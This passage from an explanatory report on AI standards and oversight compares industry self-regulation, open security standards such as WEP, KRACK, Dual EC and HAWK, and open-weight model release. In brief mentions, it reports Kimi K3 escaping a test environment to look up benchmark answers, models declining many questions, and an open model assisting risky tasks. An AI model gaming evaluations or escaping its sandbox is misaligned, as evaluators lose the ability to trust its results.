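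INPO's effect on safety is hard to isolate because every US nuclear operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC had visited the plant.

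### Implants with the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French breast implant manufacturer. EU law required an outside body to approve its products and quality system before it could sell the implants, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. This certification was compulsory, unlike most of the schemes above, but it shows how an outside audit can fail.

For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland's auditors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before each one. The auditors mainly checked documents and procedures, as the rules then allowed, and did not test the gel. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, more than 300,000 women worldwide had received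 PIP implants.

In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers like TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. But new EU rules passed that year required surprise audits at least once every five years.

PIP paid its certifier, as manufacturers usually do, and this gives certifiers some reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. But even an impartial auditor might have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and checked only the paperwork. Laboratory tests on implants picked at random from hospital stock would have been much harder to evade.

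### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

The cases differ in whether outsiders could measure the harm, who inspected the companies, what a company stood to lose if it failed inspection, and whether one company's accident hurt the others.

| | Measuring harm | Inspection | Penalty for failing | Shared exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Emissions data required by law | None from outside | Little in practice | Strong after Bhopal |
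| Boiler code | Explosions, plus pressure tests beforehand | States and insurers | No permission to run the boiler | Some, through new state laws |
| INPO | Plant faults and shutdowns | Other operators and the NRC | Higher premiums, or closure by the NRC | Very strong after Three Mile Island |
| PIP implants | Difficult without testing the gel | Announced visits by a paid certifier | Loss of the certificate, if caught | Weak |
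| Frontier AI | Partial, with little comparable public data | Mostly by auditors the developer chooses | Fines in the EU, less certain elsewhere | Probable but untested |

AI developers come closest to meeting the condition of shared exposure. There are few of them at the frontier, and a disaster traced to one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all. But shared exposure does not guarantee that they would make their models safer. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that one chemical company's accident did more damage to others after a major crisis, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory institution. The pollution studies suggest that a programme can protect an industry's reputation this way without making its members cleaner.

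AI developers also compete far more directly than nuclear operators did. A utility in Ohio could explain a mistake to one in Georgia without losing customers to it. An AI developer that describes a flaw in its safeguards may help a rival that sells to the same businesses, and one that delays a release may lose those customers.

The audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is closer to TÜV Rheinland's visits than to INPO's, because it covers procedures and not the models themselves. An inspection modelled on INPO's would need people who have trained and tested frontier models, and most of them work for the companies they would be inspecting. INPO solved this problem by borrowing staff from other operators, but AI companies would probably object to showing their unreleased models to a competitor's engineers. To avoid being deceived as PIP's inspectors were, the inspectors would also have to test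 the version customers are using, without warning, and not a copy the developer had prepared for them.

The European Commission could play a role like the NRC's for AI, because the AI Act lets it fine providers of general-purpose models. An industry body could threaten to send a developer's bad assessment to the Commission. That threat is only credible if the body is willing to report a company that helps fund it.

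The largest gap for AI is measurement. Because the law made members and non-members of Responsible Care report the same chemicals in the same way, King and Lenox could show that the program was not working. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers publish their own test results, and the AI Act requires some of them to report serious incidents to the authorities, but outsiders have no common public record for comparing companies' failures. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, investigators may never learn which model it was.

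## Does open drafting and publication help outsiders find faults?

Nobody can yet measure whether openness has improved an AI standard, because there is no common record of AI failures. Security standards are easier to judge because a researcher can prove one is faulty by breaking it.

The argument for an open process assumes that outsiders can read the standard, that some of them have the skill and motive to examine it, that one of them finds a fault, and that whoever maintains the standard then fixes it. If any of these steps fails, the fault remains.

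### Two flaws in Wi-Fi

IEEE's first Wi-Fi standard, released in 1997, included an encryption method called WEP, which scrambled each message by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits called a keystream. In a simplified example using decimal digits, if the keystream is 471 and the message is 325, adding digit by digit and dropping the tens gives 796, which the device transmits. An eavesdropper who guesses the message can subtract it from 796 and recover 471. If the device then uses 471 again and transmits 277, the eavesdropper can subtract 471 digit by digit, adding ten to any negative result, and read the second message, 806.

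A device must therefore never use the same keystream twice. WEP made each keystream from a secret key, which people rarely changed, and a 24-bit starting value that it sent unencrypted. There are about 16.8 million such values, so a network sending 1,000 packets a second would use them all in under five hours. If devices chose the values at random, a repeat would be more likely than not after about 4,800 packets.

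Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, described this and several other flaws in January 2001, and blamed the misuse of cryptographic building blocks. According to a timeline in *WEP security*, a set of lecture slides from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one group had already reported weaknesses in March 2000, and another researcher, Walker, called WEP unsafe at any key size that October. Walker's paper was a working document of IEEE's own Wi-Fi group, so criticism came from inside the process as well as outside it. Still, the first published warning took about three years to appear, and a replacement, WPA, arrived only in 2003.

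Its successor, WPA2, lasted much longer. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point (usually a router). The device installs a fresh encryption key when it receives the third. If the access point receives no acknowledgement, it sends the third message again. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that an attacker within radio range could exploit this by blocking the acknowledgement. The device would then reinstall the same key and reset its packet counter to zero. Since the keystream depends on the key and the counter, the device would repeat keystreams, the mistake that had ruined WEP.

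The attack, known as KRACK, affected almost every device that used protected Wi-Fi. The four-message exchange was 14 years old by then. Schneier (2017), in *New KRACK Attack Against Wi-Fi Encryption*, called the flaw "blindingly obvious once it's pointed out".

### How much the paywall mattered

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, blamed IEEE as an institution, not the engineers who designed WPA2. In *Falling through the KRACKs*, a 2017 post on his blog Cryptography Engineering, he complained that IEEE wrote its standards in private meetings and made them hard for researchers to obtain. IEEE's GET programme offered the Wi-Fi standard for free, but only six months after publication. Green argued that manufacturers had usually built it into their products by then. In *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, Galois, a company that verifies software, also blames the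 paywall for discouraging scientists.

Any interested person may attend the meetings, so "private" is too strong a word for them, but a researcher who only wants to check one clause is unlikely to pay a meeting fee. Researchers also have to buy the draft to read it during the 60-day public review. Vanhoef points out that researchers often skim a new standard and decide it contains nothing for them to study, and few will pay to find that out.

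Outsiders studied the standard despite the paywall, so the paywall cannot explain why KRACK went unnoticed for so long. In 2005, five researchers published a proof that the four-message exchange produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Others proved that the encryption was secure as long as the counter never repeated. Both results were correct, but the 2005 proof did not cover when a device should install the key, and nobody had checked what happened when a device used the exchange and the encryption together.

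Green's complaint about the drafting fits the facts better. The standard had no formal description of the steps a device should follow, so programmers had to piece them together from fragments of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). A remark in the text also suggested erasing the key from memory after installing it. Software on Linux and Android 6 did this, and when the third message arrived again, it installed a key of all zeros.

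Vanhoef found the flaw by reading code. He was checking a claim about OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, when he noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if a device called it twice. Access to the code may have helped him more than a free copy of the standard would have.

The standard was also harder to fix than it looked. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Release the Kraken* how to get around its official countermeasure, which they could test because they could see it.

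Dragonfly, a method for logging in with a password, offers a better comparison between open and closed drafting. IEEE added it to the Wi-Fi standard in 2011 with little input from security researchers, according to Vanhoef, and it later became part of WPA3, the successor to WPA2. Dragonfly's supporters also proposed it for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, where it met substantial criticism. The Internet Engineering Task Force develops TLS and publishes its drafts free online. Because the design was the same, the drafting process probably explains some of the difference, though this is only one case and TLS also attracts more cryptographers than Wi-Fi for other reasons.

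Freely available drafts do not guarantee a sound protocol either. Green noted in a press article on KRACK, carried by MacSurfer, that researchers were still finding bugs in TLS in 2016, after 20 years and with hundreds of people looking. The article adds that open standards often lack money for thorough review.

### A cipher chosen in public

KRACK did not break the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher WPA2 normally uses to encrypt data. The US standards agency, NIST, chose that cipher through a public competition.

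NIST announced the AES competition in 1997. The following year it accepted 15 designs, published them all and invited anyone to attack them. The entrants had the skill to do this and an unusually strong motive, since breaking a rival's cipher improved their own chances. At the first conference, in August 1998, rival cryptographers found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, almost immediately after its designers presented it. NIST picked five finalists in 1999, chose a Belgian design called Rijndael in 2000 and adopted it as AES in 2001.

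Nobody has come close to breaking the full cipher since. AES-128 scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin remains. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on 7 rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still impossible in practice because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) messages of the attacker's choosing.

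The competition only partly explains why AES has survived. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that ciphers of this type are deliberately messy and hard to untangle, while the mathematics behind other kinds of encryption has more structure for an attacker to exploit. An AES designed in secret might therefore have survived too. The competition's clearer benefit was to eliminate weak candidates before anyone depended on them, whereas IEEE's Wi-Fi group had no rival teams trying to break WEP before it shipped.

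### A known fault that stayed in the standard

Dual EC DRBG was a method for generating random numbers, which computers need to make encryption keys. NIST included it in a standard in 2006. Within about a year, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how it could contain a back door.

The generator keeps a secret number *s*. The standard also fixes two public points on a curve, *P* and *Q*, which can be multiplied by whole numbers. At each step the generator uses *sQ* to produce its output and *sP* to produce its next secret number. Suppose somebody knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. That person can take the output and multiply it by *d*:

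*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The result reveals the next secret number, and with it every later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker must first try up to 65,536 possibilities. Working out *d* from *P* and *Q* is practically impossible, but whoever chose the points could have started with *d*. Shumow and Ferguson could not show that anyone had done so.

The standard stayed in force. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had written the generator, Dual EC, and pushed it into the standard. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026), an article on the politics of encryption, recounts a Reuters report that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in a widely used product. RSA denied trying to weaken its products.

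Outsiders read the published standard and quickly found the fault, as supporters of open publication expect. But the repair came seven years later, after a leak, and not because of the mathematics. The same could happen at IEEE, where a working group can reject an objection and appeals cover only procedure. Researchers outside the committee can publish a warning, but they cannot withdraw a standard or make companies stop using it.

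### HAWK and the cost of expertise

In 2022 NIST asked for new digital signature methods that would resist attack by a future quantum computer. One candidate was HAWK, whose designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). NIST published the design, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

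Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security. The designers withdrew it because its main attraction had been its efficiency.

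Green found it striking that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than the reviewers had. So although anyone could read HAWK, too few people had spent enough time on it. Green thinks this is a general problem, because there have never been enough cryptographers to be certain about any of the hard mathematical problems that public-key encryption relies on.

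AI makes that expertise much easier to obtain, which strengthens the case for publishing drafts. The model could search HAWK for weaknesses because NIST had made the full design public. The designers had also released a deliberately weakened version as a challenge, and Anthropic's code broke it within hours. Anyone could run the code and confirm the result.

Other results are harder to check. The model took a week to find its attack on 7-round AES, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month confirming it was correct. Green warns that models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. A standards committee that receives hundreds of AI-written objections could spend most of its time on false ones, unless it asks for evidence it can run, as in HAWK's case.

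### When publication should wait

Publishing the attack on HAWK endangered nobody because HAWK was not in use. A more difficult case arose in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods, name the affected algorithms or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. The companies said that the public faces no immediate threat and that NIST's newer quantum-resistant standards do not share the weaknesses.

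Researchers normally delay publication to give others time to fix a fault, though the length of the delay varies:

| Finding | Who heard first | When the details became public | What was at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRACK | Manufacturers, July 2017 | October 2017 | Almost all protected Wi-Fi until patched |
| Attack on HAWK | HAWK's designers, June 2026 | July 2026 | Nothing in use |
| Anthropic's papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of NIST's new standards | Outside cryptographers, 16 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Nothing at the key sizes in use |
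| Weaknesses announced in December 2026 | The US government, date undisclosed | No date given | Cryptography now in use |

The case for waiting is strongest for the December weaknesses. Manufacturers could fix KRACK with a software update, but moving to new cryptography takes years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants the highest-priority services to finish moving by 2031 and everyone else by 2035, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. Until an organisation has moved, publishing the attack method would help its attackers more than its defenders, and it can act on the warning without knowing how the attack works.

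However, secrecy may not last. Two companies made these discoveries separately, so a third laboratory could make them too. Vanhoef met a smaller version of this problem in 2017, when he let OpenBSD release its fix before the agreed date. He later regretted it because an attacker could have worked out the flaw from the fix. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) recounts a New York Times report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend this research. The two companies argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries.

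Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how serious the problem is. The British agency's technology chief confirmed a new and "valid" discovery but did not identify it, and few people outside the companies and governments can verify more. After Dual EC, some cryptographers will be reluctant to accept the NSA's assurances.

Anthropic took a middle course with its lattice papers, giving drafts to outside cryptographers two weeks before publication. More than 20 cryptographers then formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group and issued a statement that the main attack fell far short of breaking NIST's current standards. Meanwhile, rumours had spread that AI had cracked internet encryption. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes Elliot Glazer, who blamed the secrecy for unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, instead blamed commentators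 who would not wait for the disclosure. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* suggests that independent reviewers publish short, dated statements of what they know, what remains confidential and what people should do. Such statements would have helped here without revealing the attack.

The review group also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attacks by their models, and how much effort had gone into those attacks. Without these reports, nobody can tell whether a standard is strong or the models have never been used to attack it.

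AI standards could need similar arrangements. If someone found a way for a dangerous model to pass a required safety test, publishing the method would help any developer who wanted to cheat. IEEE's ordinary procedure for objections could send the method to the whole balloting group, so a committee writing such a test would do better to accept confidential reports and set a date for publishing them.

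### What outsiders can see of AI standards

IEEE offers IEEE 7009 and other standards from its 2016 initiative for free through its GET programme. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, because the income helps fund the two organisations. Fort regards charging for standards as a failure to treat them as a public good.

A single standard often costs $50 to $200, which a large company can afford, but standards refer to one another, so checking one may mean buying several. A reader of Green's KRACK post who helps write security evaluation requirements for products commented that checking a single reference could cost more than $1,000. Much of that reader's group could not see the standards it was citing, which made its reviews worse.

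In the EU, a court has removed part of this barrier. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose the four standards. The same reasoning should apply to EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for AI. The ruling does not make ISO/IEC 42001 free, because the EU has not adopted it as a harmonised standard.

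The ruling also concerned finished standards, and outsiders have the most influence before a committee finishes its work. JTC 21 keeps its minutes private. IEEE makes more of its work public, but not consistently. Vanhoef found that most of IEEE's Wi-Fi and related working groups put presentations, proposed amendments and meeting notes online, and recommended emailing the engineers named in these documents. This is free but takes persistence. The IEEE 7009 group is open to anyone interested and has a public mailing list.

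That group's published list of sources consists mostly of systematic studies (about 72%) and empirical studies (14%). The list became public only when IEEE published the standard, too late for outsiders to use it during the ballot. But it includes the group's search terms, so readers can look for gaps. The terms for IEEE 7009 include "error", "harm" and "robust", but none refers to security or deliberate attacks. Before the next revision, an outsider could ask whether the group considered such attacks. It may still have considered them, because it treated the terms only as a starting point.

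Outsiders can sometimes prove that an AI standard has a loophole. The robot that complies with IEEE 7001 because it has a user manual is a counterexample that others can check, like the code that broke HAWK's challenge version. The draft European risk management standard sets no risk limit, but it is harder to prove that this is a fault. The committee left the limit out on purpose, so a critic who wants one has to persuade the committee or the legislators.

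## Does releasing models, code and research openly help oversight?

Anyone can download IEEE 7009, but outsiders need access to a particular AI system to find out whether it stops safely. Open release gives the fullest access, since anyone with a model's weights can run it privately, examine its inner workings and repeat other people's tests. Criminals get the same access, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Many safety tests require much less access, so the case for release is strongest for research into a model's internals.

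### What outsiders can do with the weights

Supporters of open release object that a few companies build the most powerful models and also report on their safety. In October 2023 Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, published a statement arguing that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists transparency among the benefits of open models, along with competition and a wider distribution of decision-making power. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI thinks open models benefit security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

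A downloaded model also stays the same, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 analysis. A researcher can therefore repeat a test on the same model a year later. If a repeated test on a hosted model gives a different result, that might mean that the first researcher made a mistake or that the company changed something.

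Research on a model's internals depends most on access to its weights. In June 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family on bad medical advice, and it began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They compared the numbers the model computed internally during good and bad answers, and isolated a pattern behind the bad ones. Suppressing that pattern largely stopped the behaviour, even in copies they had trained on other kinds of harmful advice. OpenAI published a similar result for its own GPT-4o the same month. Outsiders could repeat the whole Qwen study, but they could not check what OpenAI reported about GPT-4o's internals.

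Hosted access can also restrict ordinary testing. The Decoder reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AISI tested Moonshot's model Kimi K3. According to TechInformed, Moonshot's hosting limited the testers to a selection of their evaluations, which made their estimate of the model's overall ability less certain. Moonshot released the weights afterwards.

Other findings about open models did not require a download, because they concern behaviour that a tester can also observe through a hosted service. Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of its hacking or risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught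 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Weights have limits as evidence too. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so just holding them in memory would require about 19 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Few academic groups have that much equipment to spare. The weights also reveal little about how the developer behaved. An auditor who wants to know whether managers ignored a failed test needs the company's records, which companies do not publish with the model.

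### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards after an attack and withdraw the model. AISI warns that open release permanently ends these options, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. The developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal can keep using the old one. With the KRACK Wi-Fi flaw, by contrast, updating a phone protected its owner whatever software the attacker had.

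Publishing code carries a related risk. Mozilla's fixes for Firefox can appear in public code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which the model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Open code still helps outsiders find flaws, as it helped Vanhoef with OpenBSD. But developers now have less time to get a fix to users after publishing it.

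### Bostrom's case for partial openness

Shared methods can also speed up a race between developers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this danger in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when leading companies still published much of their research. The paper considers how openness would affect two problems with extremely advanced AI: making it do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

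Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test a safety method after the rest of its system works. With a year's lead, it can do this work and stay ahead. If its rivals have the same code, its lead may be only two months, and it must either skip the work or let someone less careful overtake it. It faces the same choice if a safety method makes its system slower.

More competitors increase the danger. If each has an independent 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three competitors (1 − 0.9³) and 88% with 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰).

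Bostrom also sees a benefit for safety. Developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get clearer feedback on the abilities. Outsiders may correct this bias, and may care more about the public good. But outsiders with full access can also make the system more powerful. He therefore judges each kind of openness separately:

| What the developer shares | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Bostrom's view |
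|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Other developers can use them, and outsiders can find mistakes | They may reveal other technical details | Clearly good if little else leaks out |
| Current capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may speed up | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals have less to fear from losing | Little | Generally good |
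| Scientific methods and source code | Outsiders can work on the most advanced systems | Rivals catch up and nobody can afford to pause | Most dangerous close to very advanced AI |

Publishing weights goes further than sharing methods or code, because it also spares rivals the cost of training. Open release can also spread faults. Bostrom notes that developers who build on the same code may all inherit the same flaw, so a world with many AI systems would not necessarily be safer than a world with one.

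He thought openness about methods was less risky in the early years, since the information would probably have spread anyway before it became dangerous. A developer could start open and close later, but a policy it can reverse is a weak promise to share the benefits of AI, which is one of the main reasons people want openness.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about competition between countries. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* as saying that the US lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, limits how far American companies can slow down. Qian replies that nobody seems able to say how large a lead would be enough. If so, people could cite the race to put off a slowdown indefinitely, however far behind the open Chinese models were.

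### The argument over marginal risk

In 2023 and 2024, the debate turned to the harm that open models might soon do. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as staged release and access for selected researchers. They also wanted standards bodies to help define which model components developers should release.

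Kapoor and colleagues asked how much danger an open model adds to what already exists, which they called its marginal risk. Suppose 10 out of 100 criminal groups can break into a hospital with existing tools, and a new open model raises the number to 12. Its marginal risk is the two additional groups, even if all 12 use it. If hospitals use the same model to repair their systems, the number of groups that can break in could fall below 10.

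*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework. An analyst first specifies the threat, then assesses the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst next gathers evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add, and estimates how hard it would be to defend against. The last step is to state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found the research of the time insufficient to determine the marginal risk. They thought people disagreed partly because earlier studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

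That conclusion was reasonable for the models of early 2024. In July of that year, a US Commerce Department agency also advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

### How far behind open models are

By 2026, researchers had much better evidence on what open models can do. AISI tested open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests.

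The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was less capable.

Epoch AI, a research group, and the researcher Sebastian Raschka have also measured the gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days an open model took to reach a score that a closed one had already achieved.

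| Measured by | Ability | Models or date | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Open models released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
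| Raschka | General | Amazon's Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were roughly 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. The gap could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind because their access to chips is limited and defences against copying from closed models are stronger.

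AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is more pessimistic about restricting access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, because open models are catching up. But even a temporary delay can be valuable. A hospital that needs four months to replace vulnerable software is much better off with a six-month delay than with none.

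Some attackers already use open models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC has also seen Russian attackers retrain open models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

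This is evidence of misuse, but it does not measure marginal risk, because the resellers may supply closed models and the agency did not estimate how many attacks each source made possible. The agency also saw no new kinds of weakness and said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The added danger is therefore mainly to organisations that have neglected their security, which may include many small hospitals and town councils.

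### Moonshot's cut to its hacking data

Moonshot tried to reduce this danger before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. It removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training but kept general coding skills. The Indian Express quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still improved on Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3%. The cuts reduced that gain from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by about a sixth.

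Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro added risk depends on the comparison. It was far more capable than Kimi K3, but an open model from DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. By that standard Moonshot's release added no risk, whereas the version without the cuts would have set a record for open models. If each developer assesses marginal risk by comparing its model only with the best open one already available, every release can look almost harmless while the total danger keeps growing. Analysts should also compare each release with what attackers could do a year or two earlier.

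The cuts make the model less useful to defenders, who must find a flaw before they can repair it. Moonshot's claim that open models help organisations secure old software is less convincing for a model with weaker hacking skills. Still, removing dangerous material from training has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because less of the dangerous knowledge remains in the weights. In August 2025, researchers from AISI and the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI reported that small models trained without certain biological material were much harder to make dangerous later. The models could still use such material if a user supplied it.

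Open release helps outsiders check only part of Moonshot's account. With enough computing power, they can measure the released model's hacking skills, but they can't repeat the comparison with the version without cuts, because it depends on a private test and a model Moonshot did not release.

### Access without a download

Developers have several ways to give outsiders some of the benefits of having a model's weights while keeping control. The researcher Toby Shevlane called this approach "structured access" in 2022.

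| Arrangement | What an outsider can examine | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted access | The model's behaviour with safeguards on | The model's version, the account and the record of every test |
| Vetted access | Its behaviour with some safeguards off as well | Who gets access, and for how long |
| Supervised access to internals | The numbers inside the model, through software the developer provides | The weights and the permitted experiments |
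| Download | The whole model, including the effects of changing it | Almost nothing once copies spread |

Vetted access already works for some government testers. TechInformed reports that in the comparison with Kimi K3, the testers examined closed American models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. They could measure dangerous abilities this way without anyone putting the weights online. An academic critic may find it harder to get such access if the developer decides who qualifies. An independent body would be better placed to choose the researchers and could require the developer to explain any refusal.

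In a staged release, the developer first limits access to a few people or releases a weaker version, then widens access later. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, taking nine months to release the full model while it looked for misuse. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. That leaves little time to find a serious problem, and a tester's warning matters only if the developer is willing to miss the deadline. A standard could help by setting a minimum testing period and specifying which results should delay the release.

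Testers may also need legal protection. Many companies' terms forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who reports a weakness could lose their account or face a lawsuit. In 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. This would protect independent researchers whom a company would never invite to test its models. It would not give them access to the weights, though, so they still could not study the models' internals.

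Developers can also keep their weights private and publish their safety methods, which is close to what Bostrom recommended. In 2024, AISI released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. If a developer publishes the test code, questions and settings along with its score, outsiders can repeat the test on the hosted model and look for errors. Some questions have to stay private, because developers could train on them and detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker. A trusted tester could hold those questions and publish only the results.

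### When developers share only with one another

Collaboration between companies can improve safety without giving outsiders any oversight. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. If one company discovers a way around its safeguards, it can warn the others before criminals use it widely. Keeping the details among members makes sense in that case, but a hospital that uses one of their models cannot tell whether its supplier received a warning or acted on it.

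To let outsiders check this without revealing the method, the members could publish how many warnings they exchanged, how long each company took to respond and how many problems remained open, and give a regulator the confidential details. Without this information, outsiders know only that the companies have agreed to talk.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed and published the results. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. Customers could compare the companies' models without either company handing over its model weights. However, each company chose what to test and publish, and either could decline to do it again. In the nuclear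 industry, INPO kept its grades private, but the NRC had its own inspectors, who could find problems that operators preferred not to report.

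## Can a standards committee keep pace with AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results within one summer. IEEE has typically taken more than five years to produce a standard in its 7000 series, which grew out of its 2016 initiative. This delay matters more for a particular test, which may be out of date within months, than for a rule about keeping logs, which can stay useful for a decade.

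### How long the IEEE standards took

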